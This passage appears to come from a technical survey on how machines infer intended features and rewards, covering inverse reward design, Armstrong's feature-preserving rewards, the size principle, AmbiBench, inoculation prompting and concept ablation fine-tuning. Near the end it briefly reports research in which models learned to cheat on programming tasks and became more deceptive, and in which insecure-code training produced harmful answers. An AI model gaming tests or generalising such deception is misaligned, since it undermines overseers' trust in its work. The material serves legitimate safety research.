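Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, worked out how a machine could get such probabilities from a hand-written reward. In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that works well on dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which she never thought about, so her reward may give lava any value.

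"Inverse Reward Design" proposes that a robot treat the reward written by its designer, Alice, as evidence of what she wants, and interpret it in light of the environment she had in mind. The paper assumes that designers are more likely to write rewards that produce better behaviour in training, judged by what they really want.

In the formula, a list of weights *w* gives the value of each feature, and a route's reward is the sum of each weight times the amount of that feature on the route. Let *w̃* be the weights Alice wrote, and *φ̃* the average amounts of each feature on the robot's routes when it follows *w̃* in training. The probability that *w* is what she really wants is then

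P(*w* given *w̃*) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(*β* *w*·*φ̃*) / *Z*(*w*).

P(*w*) is the probability of *w* before seeing her reward, and *β* measures how good she is at designing rewards. *Z*(*w*) adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written, so a *w* doesn't get a higher probability just because it scores all routes highly.

For example, suppose the robot can reach the target over six cells of dirt or four cells of grass, and Alice's reward sends it over the dirt. Each dirt cell costs 1. Under hypothesis A, a grass cell costs 2, so the routes are worth −6 and −8. Under hypothesis B, a grass cell costs 1, so they are worth −6 and −4. Suppose also that the only other reward she could have written would have sent the robot over the grass. With *β* = 1, the chance that she writes the reward she did is

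under A: e^(−6) / (e^(−6) + e^(−8)) = 0.88;

under B: e^(−6) / (e^(−6) + e^(−4)) = 0.12.

If A and B were equally likely at first, A now has a probability of 0.88.

Now suppose each lava cell is worth either +10 or −10, with equal probability. The training map has no lava, so the formula multiplies this value by zero for both rewards Alice could have written. The fractions stay the same, and lava is still equally likely to be good or bad. Training gives no information about lava because a reward that penalised it would have led to the same routes as one that didn't.

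Red and palladium always went together in training, so a written reward, like the labels, is evidence only about the sum of their weights. The initial probabilities alone determine how that sum divides between colour and metal.

### Planning for the worst case

If lava is equally likely to be worth +10 and −10, its average value is 0. A robot that maximises average reward will walk through lava as if it were free, just like one that ignores lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging over many possible rewards leads to the same plan as using the average reward, so the robot gains nothing from knowing how uncertain it is. They therefore used a worst-case rule. Their planner draws a sample of weights from the inferred distribution and picks the route that does best under the least favourable weights:

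best route = the *ξ* that maximises min over sampled *w* of *w*·*φ*(*ξ*),

where *φ*(*ξ*) lists the amounts of each feature on route *ξ*.

Suppose the robot can cross three cells of dirt and one of lava, or take a detour over six cells of dirt. The averages are −3 and −6, so a planner that compared averages would cross the lava. The worst cases are −13 and −6, so the planner, which compares worst cases, takes the detour.

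The planner can find the worst weights for a whole route or for each cell separately. Doing it for each cell is more cautious and was also much more reliable in their tests. They suggest this is because, for each kind of terrain, the sample then needs only one set of weights that penalises it, rather than a single set that penalises every kind at once.

A worst-case score also depends on what counts as zero. If a designer records every feature as a difference from what action 2 would produce, action 2 always scores 0, and the planner chooses it unless action 1 is better under every sampled set of weights. Recording the features as differences from action 1 would favour action 1 in the same way. To avoid this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared each reward with a reference point. They tried using the robot's starting position, the average features in training, and the full range of possible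 routes. The training average worked best. With that reference point, a robot in doubt tries to reproduce the mix of features from training, which brings the worst-case rule close to the fourth rule.

Sampling can weaken the rule. If the metal hypothesis has a probability of 0.04, a sample of ten includes it only about a third of the time, while a sample of 100 includes it 98% of the time. With a sample of ten, the planner would put the vanadium cube in the rube bin about two times out of three.

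### Lavaland and later versions

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a small simulated world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. They compared robots that used the inference and the cautious planner with robots that took the written reward literally, and counted how many runs touched lava. There were four versions of the task:

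- the robot had a feature for lava, but Alice had never considered its weight;
- two sets of sensor readings identified the terrain and agreed throughout training, but lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other;
- the robot had no feature for lava and received 50 raw numbers per cell, which a linear rule fitted to examples of dirt, grass and target turned into a reward;
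- a classifier first used the raw numbers to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on that label.

In the first two versions, the cautious robot reliably avoided the problem, and it did about as well with the linear rule on raw numbers. Every method did much worse with the classifier. The classifier had no label for lava, so it had a good chance of classifying at least one lava cell as a target, and that cell would then count as valuable under the reward.

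The two-sensor version most resembles the factory case, because two features that always agreed in training later disagree. The cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed. A machine that chooses which objects to collect could similarly take red cubes with palladium, but the sorting machine can't choose its objects.

The experiments used simulated designers and simple rewards. The method also works only if something close to the true reward is among the candidates. For example, if the robot recorded terrain as amounts of red, green and blue, perhaps no weighted sum of the three would capture what Alice wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that the cautious robot avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as lava. They expected it would be essential to use the remaining uncertainty to ask the designer questions.

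*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) added such questions, in which a person compares possible rewards by the behaviour they produce in a training environment. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extended them to environments the robot meets after training. The robot collects these environments in batches, asks about them and carries its updated probabilities into the next batch. In one experiment, each new batch contained features that had been zero in all earlier ones. The robot reached the best possible performance after about 40 updates, compared with at most 30 when all features were present from the start.

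That is quick, but a program that knew the true reward answered the questions, and a real person might find them much harder. The robot also had a weight for every feature from the beginning, even while the feature was always zero, whereas the factory's machine had no weight for the metal until the scanner arrived.

Liampas also compared several cautious planners. The best of those tested did not use the worst case but subtracted the variance of the possible rewards from their average. For the red cube with vanadium, this gives

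rube bin: 10*p* − 9 − 100*p*(1 − *p*);

blegg bin: 1 − 2*p* − 4*p*(1 − *p*).

| Rule, if nobody can answer | When the cube goes in the rube bin |
|---|---|
| Ignore the metal | always |
| Average | *p* above 0.83 |
| Average minus variance | *p* above 0.98 |
| Worst case | only if *p* = 1 |

This compromise depends on the units of the payoffs. If the factory counted in pence instead of pounds, the averages would be 100 times as large but the variances 10,000 times as large, and the machine would be more cautious about the same cube. The designer therefore has to choose how heavily to penalise variance. When the penalty was too strong, Liampas's robots showed "blindness to success", staying where the reward was certain and neglecting their goal. In an extreme case, a robot might choose an action known to be harmful over a useful one whose value was uncertain.

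### Variables left out of an objective

A sorting machine that gives no weight to the metal puts some cubes in the wrong bin. A machine that can also change its surroundings may do more harm, because it can destroy things that have no weight in its reward without lowering that reward.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Inverse Reward Design*, had described this danger in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a response to Jaron Lanier's essay *The Myth Of AI* (2014). Russell warned that if an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values, which may be very bad for people who care about one of them. Lanier had argued that the danger lies in the physical equipment a program controls and that worrying about the program is a distraction. Russell's warning also depends on the equipment, since a system can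 push a variable to an extreme only if it can affect it. But Russell also showed how a program's objective can go wrong even when nobody wants to do harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, examined when the warning holds. In one of their examples, a system recommends content to users, and its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four amounts. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the amounts can add up to at most 100.

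Suppose the amounts start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a total of 16, and none can fall below zero. The designers reward only revenue and quality, because these are easier to measure. The reward is highest when revenue and quality are each √50, or about 7.1, and the other two are zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start. The reward doesn't penalize diversity or well-being, but any attention they use could be used to increase the reward instead.

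The general proof follows the same reasoning. If the system has settled on a final state and some left-out attribute is above its minimum, the system could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resource to raise a rewarded one. This would increase the reward, so the state wasn't final. The argument requires the attributes to compete for a shared resource. Russell was therefore right to say "often", because a system gains nothing by changing a variable that doesn't compete with anything it is rewarded for.

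Economists study a similar problem. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that when someone designs incentives for another person but can't fully observe what that person does, rewarding a measurable proxy may lead to results the designer didn't want.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under the worst-case rule, if people know only that the system will increase its reward, they get the best guaranteed result by switching it off at once. Otherwise it might sacrifice a huge amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue. They get a better guarantee by assuming that the system wastes nothing and works slowly enough for people to update its reward.

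Keeping the left-out attributes constant also solves the problem. In the example, if diversity and well-being stay at 6 each, they account for 72 of the 100. The system can then raise revenue and quality to √14, or about 3.7 each, for a total of 19.5. The best possible total is 20, with all four at 5. As long as the reward matches what people want when the other attributes are fixed, every increase in reward is a real improvement. But the system has to keep many things constant, and nobody has a full list of them.

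### Keeping features as they were in training

Armstrong proposed a way to do this without a list, and offered it as an answer to Russell's warning. His feature-preserving reward uses the model's own probabilities to measure how unusual a situation is. Let *R* be the original reward, let max be its highest value in training, and let *Q* be the probability that the training model gives to the situation. The new reward is

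(max − *R*) × log *Q*.

Log *Q* is negative for anything less than certain, and very negative for anything very unlikely. The aim is for the machine to achieve a high *R* while staying in situations like those in its training.

The formula does not achieve this. When *R* reaches its maximum, the bracket is zero, so the product is zero however small *Q* is. The penalty therefore vanishes when the machine has maximized the original reward, which is also when an extreme solution is most likely.

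Armstrong's example of an AI system that replaces happy people with humanoid robots shows the problem. Suppose 60% of the people in training were happy, and the model gives a happy-looking robot a probability of one in a million. The table uses natural logarithms, and its last column shows the simplest additive penalty, *R* + *α* log *Q*, with *α* = 0.1.

| Situation | *R* | *Q* | Product | Additive penalty |
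|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy person | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Sad person | 0 | 0.4 | −0.92 | −0.09 |
| Happy-looking robot | 1 | 0.000001 | 0 | −0.38 |

The product gives the happy person and the robot the same score, so it provides no protection in the case Armstrong designed it for. With the additive penalty, the robot scores lower than even a sad person.

The product can also reward unlikely objects. In Armstrong's reward with the wrong sign on red, a rube painted blue scores 2, while the highest score in training is 1. If *Q* for the painted rube is one in a million, the product is (1 − 2) × (−13.8) = 13.8, and an even less likely object would score higher. Capping the original reward at its training maximum would remove this incentive, but the penalty would still be zero at the maximum.

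Armstrong mentions that a designer could instead add a term to the reward. An additive penalty is a clear improvement because it discourages strangeness without forbidding it. With *α* = 0.1, each tenfold drop in probability lowers the score by 0.23. An ordinary rube then scores 0.95 and one painted blue scores 0.62, so the machine leaves its rubes unpainted. With *α* = 0.05, the scores become 0.97 and 1.31, so the machine starts painting. The designer has to choose *α* without knowing how large a reward the machine might find in some unlikely situation.

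Neither version determines where the machine should put the red cube with vanadium. In training, the rube bin never contained vanadium and the blegg bin never contained anything red, so either choice would be unprecedented. The machine can follow the rule only if it is allowed to set the cube aside. The rule is more useful to a machine that buys stock or changes objects, because it can avoid creating unusual combinations.

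### What caution costs

Almost every new situation differs from training in some way. Suppose each object has 1,000 independent features, and each feature has a 1% chance of taking a value the machine has not seen. The chance that an object has no new values is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000, so a machine that stopped whenever it found a new value would stop for nearly every object.

The date always takes a new value after training, so *Q* is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Armstrong suggests a lower limit on the penalty to avoid infinite values. But if the limit is −20, an ordinary happy person tomorrow and a happy-looking robot tomorrow both get a penalty of −20. The additive version then gives both a score of −1, so the date penalty hides the difference between the person and the robot. The machine would also unfairly penalize people as abnormal if they lacked a trait that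 everyone in the training data happened to have.

Letting the date vary, as Armstrong proposes, can mean leaving it out when calculating *Q*, so that a situation counts as unusual only if its other features are. For two features that always went together, a designer can let them separate by multiplying their individual probabilities. In a training batch of 60 rubes and 40 bleggs, the probability of a red object with vanadium is zero. If colour and metal may vary independently, it becomes

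Q(red) × Q(vanadium) = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24,

compared with 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for a red object with palladium. The vanadium cube is then hardly unusual at all.

He also suggests adding more kinds of examples to the training data. If the data includes robots as negative examples, the machine can learn from the reward itself to tell robots from people, so it depends less on the penalty.

In one of Armstrong's examples, a medical system learns from healthy people, whose digestion and brain activity both work well. If the two could vary separately, the system could concentrate on protecting brain activity. In another, a self-driving taxi learns from trips to the airport on which every passenger arrived alive, with their luggage, in a yellow car. A system that copies these trips has no basis for giving the passengers' lives more weight than the car's colour. If the speed can vary while the other features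 stay fixed, the taxi can drive faster than the human drivers did without risking the passengers. The taxi will also stay yellow, which is unnecessary but does little harm.

Armstrong warns that every feature allowed to vary gives the machine another way to go wrong. Some features, such as the date or the serial number on a crate, can safely vary in almost any task, and designers could reuse a standard list of them. The metal does not belong on that list, because the decorator who wants red cubes would let it vary and the manager who sells palladium would not. A feature nobody has thought of can't be listed, so the designer also needs a default. If new features may vary by default, the machine ignores the metal. If they must stay fixed, it sets aside every vanadium cube until someone decides what to do with them.

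## Inferring the intended feature from examples and instructions

The factory would have less need for a default if training had shown the machine which features could vary. A learner can't infer this from the labels alone, but it may also know how someone chose the examples, and the person who labels an object can name the feature that matters or give a reason for the label.

### Three objects from the rube bin

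Suppose all 16 kinds of object are equally common, and someone takes three objects at random from the rube bin. All three are red, smooth, dark cubes. This result would be unlikely if "rube" meant any red object, because the bin would then hold eight kinds, but it would be certain if "rube" meant only a red, smooth, dark cube.

Tenenbaum (1999), in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, turned this reasoning into the size principle. Let *h* be a possible meaning and |*h*| the number of kinds it covers. The probability of drawing a particular set of *n* examples is then

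1/|*h*|^*n* if they all fit *h*, and 0 if any of them does not.

| Meaning of "rube" | Kinds covered | Probability of one ordinary rube | Probability of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 8 | 1/8 | 1/512 |
| Red cube | 4 | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| Red, smooth, dark cube | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A learner would still prefer "red" after three rubes only if its prior probability for "red" was more than 512 times its prior probability for the narrowest meaning. After ten rubes, that ratio would have to be over a billion.

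The table leaves out meanings such as "smooth cube". If "rube" can require any combination of the four features, including none, there are 16 meanings. If they start out equally likely, the probability that a given feature is required after *n* rubes is 1/(1 + 2^(−*n*)), which is 8/9 after three. The probability that all four are required is (8/9)^4, or 0.62, after three rubes and 0.996 after ten, so the learner ends up treating every feature as essential.

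On Armstrong's belt, the learner would have no grounds for that conclusion. The supervisor labels whatever objects arrive, and what she means by "rube" has no effect on which ones do. She would label a red, smooth, dark cube "rube" under all three meanings in the table, so the three likelihoods are equal and the examples don't favour any of the meanings. Psychologists call it strong sampling when the examples are drawn from the concept itself, and weak sampling when someone labels objects that turned up for other reasons.

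Strong sampling doesn't help in the strict factory either. If every red object in the building is a smooth, dark cube, then a random red object is certain to be one, and all three meanings again make the examples equally probable. The size of a meaning should include only objects that someone could have drawn. A learner therefore needs to know which objects were available and how the examples were chosen. If it wrongly assumes that mixed objects were in the bin but were never drawn, it won't classify any of them as rubes.

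Tenenbaum tested his account on eight people with a number game. A computer program accepts some of the whole numbers up to 100. Players see a few accepted numbers and rate how likely the program is to accept others. After seeing only 16, people gave most numbers similar ratings, with 8 a little ahead of 9. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they were nearly certain that the program accepted only powers of two, although "even numbers" also fits all four. The range contains 50 even numbers and six powers of two from 2 to 64, so one example favours powers of two by a factor of about 8, and four examples by about 4,800.

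Tenenbaum's model explained 91% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 74% for a version without the size principle. But the principle works only after somebody has ruled out the meanings that nobody would intend. The model included only 5,083 sets of numbers, all of them either unbroken ranges or familiar groups such as squares and multiples. "Powers of two except 32" is a smaller set that also fits the four examples, and the size principle would have favoured it if Tenenbaum had included it. In the factory, the principle would likewise favour "red, smooth, dark cubes made in this building" over "red, smooth, dark cubes".

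### Do people care who chose the examples?

Tenenbaum also ran a version with invented words. People who saw one Dalmatian called a "blicket" extended the word to some other dogs, while those who saw three Dalmatians mostly used it only for Dalmatians. If the word meant "dog", it would be a strange coincidence for all three to be the same breed.

Similar examples suggest that a word has a narrow meaning only if they were sampled from everything the word covers. In 2007, Fei Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people take this into account. Every participant saw three similar objects with the same name. For some, a teacher who knew the word had picked all three. The others saw one named object, picked two more themselves and learned that both were correct. In this second group, the objects were similar because the participants had chosen similar ones, so they should have extended the word more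 widely than the first group. They did, and the difference was very large, at about 1.5 standard deviations among 14 adults.

Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (2016), repeated the test five times, with between 41 and 500 participants. Their estimates of the effect ranged from 0.17 to 0.71 standard deviations, and only the two largest were clearly above zero. Pooling their estimates with the original results for adults and children gave 0.53, about a third of the original estimate for adults. The two largest estimates came from experiments in which objects of the same type varied less. But Lewis and Frank warn against attributing the larger effects to any single change, because those two experiments had the same design and still gave different estimates.

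In other experiments, people have also followed the size principle only some of the time. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed it more often when they knew the examples came from the concept, but still not consistently. Lewis and Frank also cite work by Spencer, Perone and colleagues in which people no longer narrowed the meaning when they saw the examples one after another, as objects on a belt arrive, instead of side by side.

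People were the learners in these experiments, but a program that learns from a person must account for how people choose examples when they teach.

### Examples chosen to teach

Someone who wants to be understood doesn't pick examples at random. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe a teacher and a learner who each take the other into account. Let *h* be the concept and *d* the examples. The teacher favours examples that would lead the learner to the right concept:

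P_teacher(*d* given *h*) ∝ P_learner(*h* given *d*)^*α*,

where *α* measures how hard the teacher tries to find the best ones. The learner knows this and applies Bayes' rule:

P_learner(*h* given *d*) ∝ P_teacher(*d* given *h*) × P(*h*).

Each formula depends on the other, so the solution is a pair of strategies that are consistent with each other. One way to find them is to start with a simple learner and update the two strategies in turn.

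Suppose a teacher can show two objects, both of them rubes, and "rube" means either "red" or "red cube". If it means "red cube", she has to show two red cubes. If it means "red", she can show two red cubes or a red cube and a red egg. Take *α* = 1, and start with a learner who thinks both meanings equally likely after two red cubes. The red egg would settle the matter, so a teacher who means "red" shows it twice as often as a second cube, and shows two cubes only a third of the time. A learner who knows this and sees two cubes lowers the probability of "red" to

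(1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 1/4.

That makes two cubes an even worse way to teach "red", so the teacher avoids them more. Further rounds bring the probability to 1/6, then 1/8, and eventually towards zero. The learner concludes that if the teacher had meant colour, she would have varied the shape.

If the factory has no red eggs, both teachers have to show two red cubes, and the probability stays at one half. It should also stay at one half if the teacher never thought of shape. Armstrong's supervisor represents only colour, so two red cubes seem to her enough to teach "red". A learner that assumes she considered shape and deliberately kept it constant will confidently conclude that shape matters. The inference is only as reliable as the teacher's understanding of what the learner might get wrong, so it fails for any feature the teacher can't perceive.

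When people can see the alternatives, they choose examples much as the model predicts. Shafto and colleagues had students teach the position of a rectangle on a board by marking points inside or outside it. Two points in opposite corners are the best pair of inside points, because they differ as much as two members of the concept can. After adjusting for area, 87% of the inside points were in corners. Of the outside points, 97% were in the band closest to the rectangle, where they rule out slightly larger rectangles.

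Other students guessed the rectangle from two points. Those who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the points in the corners, but those who had picked the points themselves did not. No student had a live partner, so the results show what people expect of a teacher, and people may trust a bad teacher less.

*Pedagogical learning* (2017) looked at a more realistic task, in which people taught patterns of text characters by giving strings that did or didn't match. Their examples came in clusters, and the order carried information. Most learning algorithms discard this information because they assume that examples are independent and that their order is irrelevant. Adding a model of the teacher to an existing algorithm let it use some of this information. But such a model needs to fit the way the data were collected. Somebody who labels 10,000 photographs from a queue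 isn't choosing examples to teach with, so an algorithm that assumes they are will infer hints they didn't intend.

### Instructions with the feature left out

A person can also just say which feature counts. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, compared what people and language models learn from instructions with what they learn from examples. Their benchmark, AmbiBench, has six tasks, in each of which the learner reads a short sentence and answers X or Y. The tasks come in three pairs, and both tasks in a pair use the same sentences:

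- whether the subject is a human or an animal, and whether the place is indoors or outdoors;
- whether the sentence mentions a religious leader, and whether the pronoun is "he" or "she";
- whether the sentence has a proper noun, and whether it contains a negation.

In one experiment, the learner saw two labelled sentences in which the features agreed, such as one about a hawk in a canyon and one about a director in a museum. It then had to label a sentence in which the features conflicted, such as one about a hiker in a meadow. The instruction either named the feature or replaced its name with "category withheld".

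When the intended feature was withheld, people and many of the models scored about 50%, as expected, because nothing showed which feature was meant. The exception was negation, which people got right every time. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation is especially salient to people, though not to the models. The perfect score reflects salience and doesn't show that people inferred the task. Anyone who always goes by negation will also score zero when the intended feature is the proper noun, because the sentences and instruction look the same in both tasks. The sample was also small, with about 50 participants answering one question each, or eight or nine people per task.

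When the instructions named the feature, people were perfect on five of the six tasks, and OpenAI's two largest models trained on human feedback did almost as well. The other models did poorly, including a 175-billion-parameter model without that training.

In another experiment, the instruction never named the feature, but the learner labelled 20 sentences in a row and saw the right answer after each. The two features varied independently, so conflict cases soon appeared. The chance that both features still fit the answers is 1 in 16 after five sentences and about 1 in 500,000 after 20. The best model, text-davinci-002, did significantly better than the 96 human participants, but Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling it superhuman, since people may have got tired or distracted. Every model fell well short of an ideal learner that answers perfectly as soon as the examples identify the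 feature.

The models were worse at naming the feature than at using it. When the researchers asked them to name the withheld category after 20 examples, even the best models only sometimes identified the religious leader and proper noun categories, and they struggled with the other four.

Practice on ambiguous tasks helped a great deal. The researchers took a large model that had no training on human feedback and fine-tuned it on 272 prompts from four of the tasks. On the other two tasks, whose features it had not practised, it then matched text-davinci-002 overall and beat it over the first eight sentences. A control model fine-tuned on similar prompts in which only one feature varied didn't improve at all. The first model had apparently learned to compare candidate features and drop those that fail, which a model can't practise when there is only one candidate.

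Tamkin and colleagues also tested a more practical case, in which a model writes commands that create online storage. Both examples in the prompt happened to involve Japanese names and a data centre in Japan. When the next request came from someone with a non-Japanese name, text-davinci-002 sometimes changed the data centre, and it did so far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one more example with a name of the same origin almost eliminated the problem. But a user would have to notice the problem first, which may be hard when a real command can have dozens of settings.

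These models are from 2022, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. "Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations" (Si et al., 2023) found that GPT-3-family models tended to go by sentiment rather than punctuation when both fitted the examples. Naming a feature often moved a model towards it, but a strong preference for another feature was hard to overcome. Results were similar in the contests between text features, where naming the intended feature usually helped models fine-tuned in 2026.

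### Labels that come with a reason

A supervisor can attach a reason to each label instead of giving one instruction for the whole task. In image tasks, the reason is often a mark around the part of the picture that matters. Developers have used such marks to train models that answer questions about pictures, because these models can often answer correctly from the wording of the question alone.

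In 2020 Robik Shrestha and colleagues found that several such methods worked just as well when the marks were random, so the improvement could not have come from people's knowledge of what mattered. They attributed it to regularisation, meaning that the extra requirement kept the models from fitting the training questions too closely.

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, replied with a method whose gains do depend on the marks. They trained a model to do four things besides answering correctly:

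- give the right answer when it receives only the marked regions;
- be unsure when it receives only the unmarked ones;
- give unmarked regions little weight in an attribution map;
- produce a map that resembles the marks.

They tested the models on a different mix of question types from the one in training, which makes guessing from the wording less useful.

| Data set | Where the marks came from | Accuracy without marks | With real marks | With random marks |
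|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI | the program that drew the scenes | 36.8% | 43.8% | 33.3% |
| GQA | records of the objects each question concerns | 31.8% | 34.9% | 29.9% |
| VQA-HAT | people | 28.8% | 31.2% | 27.5% |

Random marks lowered accuracy on all three data sets, so this method, unlike the earlier ones, uses the information in the marks. Some of the gain on CLEVR-XAI doesn't require marks, though, because hiding random parts of the pictures during training already raised accuracy to 39.1%. A stronger model that started at 73.8% on the same data gained only about one percentage point. The data set with marks made by people had the smallest gain in the table, but it also had the fewest training examples.

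Ying and colleagues also checked whether a model that seems to use the right regions does better on the new mix of questions. Accuracy on ordinary test questions predicted accuracy on the new mix with a correlation of 0.86, and adding their measures of correct reasoning did not improve the prediction. So a trainer can't use such measures instead of a test to find out how a classifier will handle conflict cases.

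In the factory, marks also can't separate a rube's colour from its texture, because marks only show where to look and both features are in the same place. A supervisor who draws a line around the cube rules out the belt and the wall behind it, but doesn't show whether the intended feature is the red colour or the smooth texture.

When several features occur together, a trainer can use words to indicate which one is meant. In "Tell me why!" (2022), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning to find the odd object in a group. In one experiment, the odd object differed from the rest in colour, shape and texture all at once, so the rewards didn't show which difference counted. Some agents also had to predict a short explanation after each choice, and for a given agent the explanations always referred to the same feature. The researchers then tested the agents on groups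 where one object had the odd colour, another the odd shape and another the odd texture. The agents tended to choose by the feature in their explanations. Since they had all received the same rewards for the same choices, the explanations caused the difference in which feature they used.

The agents didn't need explanations at test time, plausibly because predicting a sentence about colour requires an agent to represent colour clearly, which makes colour easier to use when it chooses. The explanations came from a program, however, and were always correct and consistent. The shoppers who overlooked the position of the stockings showed that a person's reasons may be neither. Armstrong's supervisor would honestly write "because it is red" beside every rube, which would teach the machine to sort by colour even if the manager wants it to sort by palladium.

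### Naming the unwanted feature

When a developer fine-tunes a language model, the training data may teach it an unwanted trait along with something useful. In inoculation prompting, which two groups described in October 2025, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait during training and removes the instruction afterwards.

Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When they included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training and removed it afterwards, the model wrote in capitals but still answered in English. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model's general behaviour.

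This is similar to blocking. Kamin's rats didn't need another cue for the shock because the noise already predicted it. Likewise, the model doesn't have to learn to use Spanish because the instruction already predicts it. It still has to learn to use capitals, which the instruction doesn't predict.

The same reasoning suggests that inoculation could fail in the factory. Spanish and capitals are separate aspects of an answer, each with its own error, whereas colour and shape compete to explain a single label. If the trainer wants shape and adds the instruction "call red objects rubes", a model that follows it gets every training label right by colour. That leaves almost no error from which to learn shape, so when the trainer removes the instruction, the model is roughly where it started. The method is more useful if colour predicts the label only most of the time, because shape can then account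 for the rest. Nevan Wichers and colleagues, the other group, reported an improvement on a similar kind of task, rating restaurant reviews in which one topic was correlated with high scores.

An instruction can also change how a model generalises from a reward. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained models on programming tasks that the models could pass by cheating. Models that learned to cheat also became more deceptive and harmful in other settings. When the researchers added a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable, the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, although the models still cheated and the rewards were the same. Without that line, cheating broke the rules, and the models seem to have generalised from breaking rules to other misbehaviour. The drawback is that the cheating remains, and Tan and colleagues also note that some prompts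 can still bring out a trait after inoculation.

### Removing a feature during training

A developer can instead hide the unwanted feature from the part of the model that is learning. Helena Casademunt and colleagues (2025) call their version concept ablation fine-tuning. They look for a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the unwanted concept, and remove it from every activation while they fine-tune the model. If *v* is that direction, with length 1, an activation *h* becomes

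*h* − (*h* · *v*) *v*.

After training, they stop removing it.

The two-feature linear classifier shows why this can work. As before, colour has size 2, shape has size 1, and training stops when the margin reaches 1. A rube is (2, 1) and a blegg is (−2, −1). After ordinary training, the classifier labels a red egg, (2, −1), a rube. If the trainer removes the colour direction, (1, 0), during training, the rube becomes (0, 1) and the blegg becomes (0, −1). Only shape can then reduce the error, so its weight rises to 1 while the weight on colour stays at 0. When the trainer restores colour after training, the red egg scores −1 and the classifier labels it a blegg.

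The direction must come from something other than the training labels. The difference between the average rube and the average blegg points along (2, 1), because colour and shape change together. Removing that direction reduces both objects to (0, 0) and leaves nothing to learn from. Casademunt and colleagues found some of their directions with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many components that a person or another model can try to name. Ordinary text mentions red things of many shapes, so an autoencoder trained on it may separate colour from shape.

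In one task, the model saw two multiple-choice questions on different subjects, and the correct letters always matched in training. Removing the directions for one subject made the model more likely to choose the other subject's answer when the letters later differed, though this worked better for some pairs of subjects than for others. Another experiment used a data set of insecure code; training on it makes models give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Removing the directions the researchers judged undesirable reduced those answers about tenfold, with no loss of performance on the training task.

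This approach needs no new examples or changes to the instruction, so it is attractive when conflict cases are hard to produce. But the trainer still has to recognise the unwanted feature among the components, and the model has to represent that feature separately from the wanted one.

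## Training several candidate classifiers and asking which one was meant

A trainer has to know that a feature is present before removing it or naming it in an instruction. A trainer who doesn't know can train several classifiers that all fit the labels, find an object that they classify differently, and ask the supervisor where it belongs. In the factory, the trainer could ask about a red egg, because a classifier that sorts by colour and one that sorts by shape would put it in different bins.

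### Answering only when the candidates agree

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) called the first part of this task "inductive ambiguity identification". Induction means inferring a general rule from examples, and the learner has to notice when its examples support more than one rule. In the tank story, a program that could do this would have reported that two rules fit the photographs, one separating tanks from no tanks and the other separating cloudy days from sunny ones. It could then have asked the researchers which rule they meant, in words or by generating a picture of a tank in sunshine.

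Taylor and her co-authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), on the same research programme, connects the problem with KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning. A KWIK learner must either answer correctly or output "I don't know", which it may do only a limited number of times. Each time it outputs "I don't know", it is shown the correct answer. If it starts with a finite list of rules, one of them correct, it can output "I don't know" whenever the remaining rules disagree. Each answer it is shown then eliminates at least one rule, so a learner that starts with four rules needs to be shown at most three answers.

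*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) applies the same idea to programs that translate sentences into a formal language. Among the rules it considers, the program uses all those that match every training example. If they all give the same answer for a new input, the program returns it. Otherwise, it returns "don't know".

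If the true rule is in *M* and the training labels are correct, the true rule is also in *C*, so any answer that all the rules in *C* agree on must be right. No program with the same rules and examples could safely answer more often, because when two rules in *C* disagree, either could be the true one.

In the factory, such a program would answer "don't know" for all 14 mixed kinds of object, even if it considered only the four rules that each follow a single visible feature, because every mixed object has at least one feature pointing to each label.

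### How much one answer can tell

Ordinary rubes are both red and cube-shaped, so even a thousand of them can't show whether the supervisor sorts by colour or by shape. Her label for a single red egg is good evidence, even if she sometimes makes mistakes. If colour and shape are equally likely beforehand and she mislabels 5% of objects, then her calling the red egg a rube makes it 95% likely that she sorts by colour.

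For a red egg, the colour candidate gives the label "rube" a probability of 0.95, and the shape candidate gives it 0.05. If she labels the egg "rube", colour becomes 19 times as likely as shape. A second answer of the same kind makes it 361 times as likely.

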